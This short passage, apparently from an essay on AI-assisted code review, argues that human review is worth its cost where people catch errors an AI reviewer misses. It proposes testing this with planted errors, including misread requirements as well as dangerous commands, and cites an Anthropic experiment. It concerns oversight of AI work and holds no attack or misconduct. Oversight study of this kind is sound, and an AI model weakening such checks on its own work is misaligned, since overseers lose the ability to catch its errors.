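Human review is therefore most justified for changes where a person is likely to notice something the AI misses. A company could measure this by sending the same planted errors to human and AI reviewers. The errors should include misunderstood requirements as well as dangerous commands, because Anthropic tested only dangerous commands. If people catch half of the misread requirements that the AI approved, their hours are worth paying for, but if they catch as few of the AI's misses as they did in Anthropic's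 experiment, the company should move those hours to other checks.
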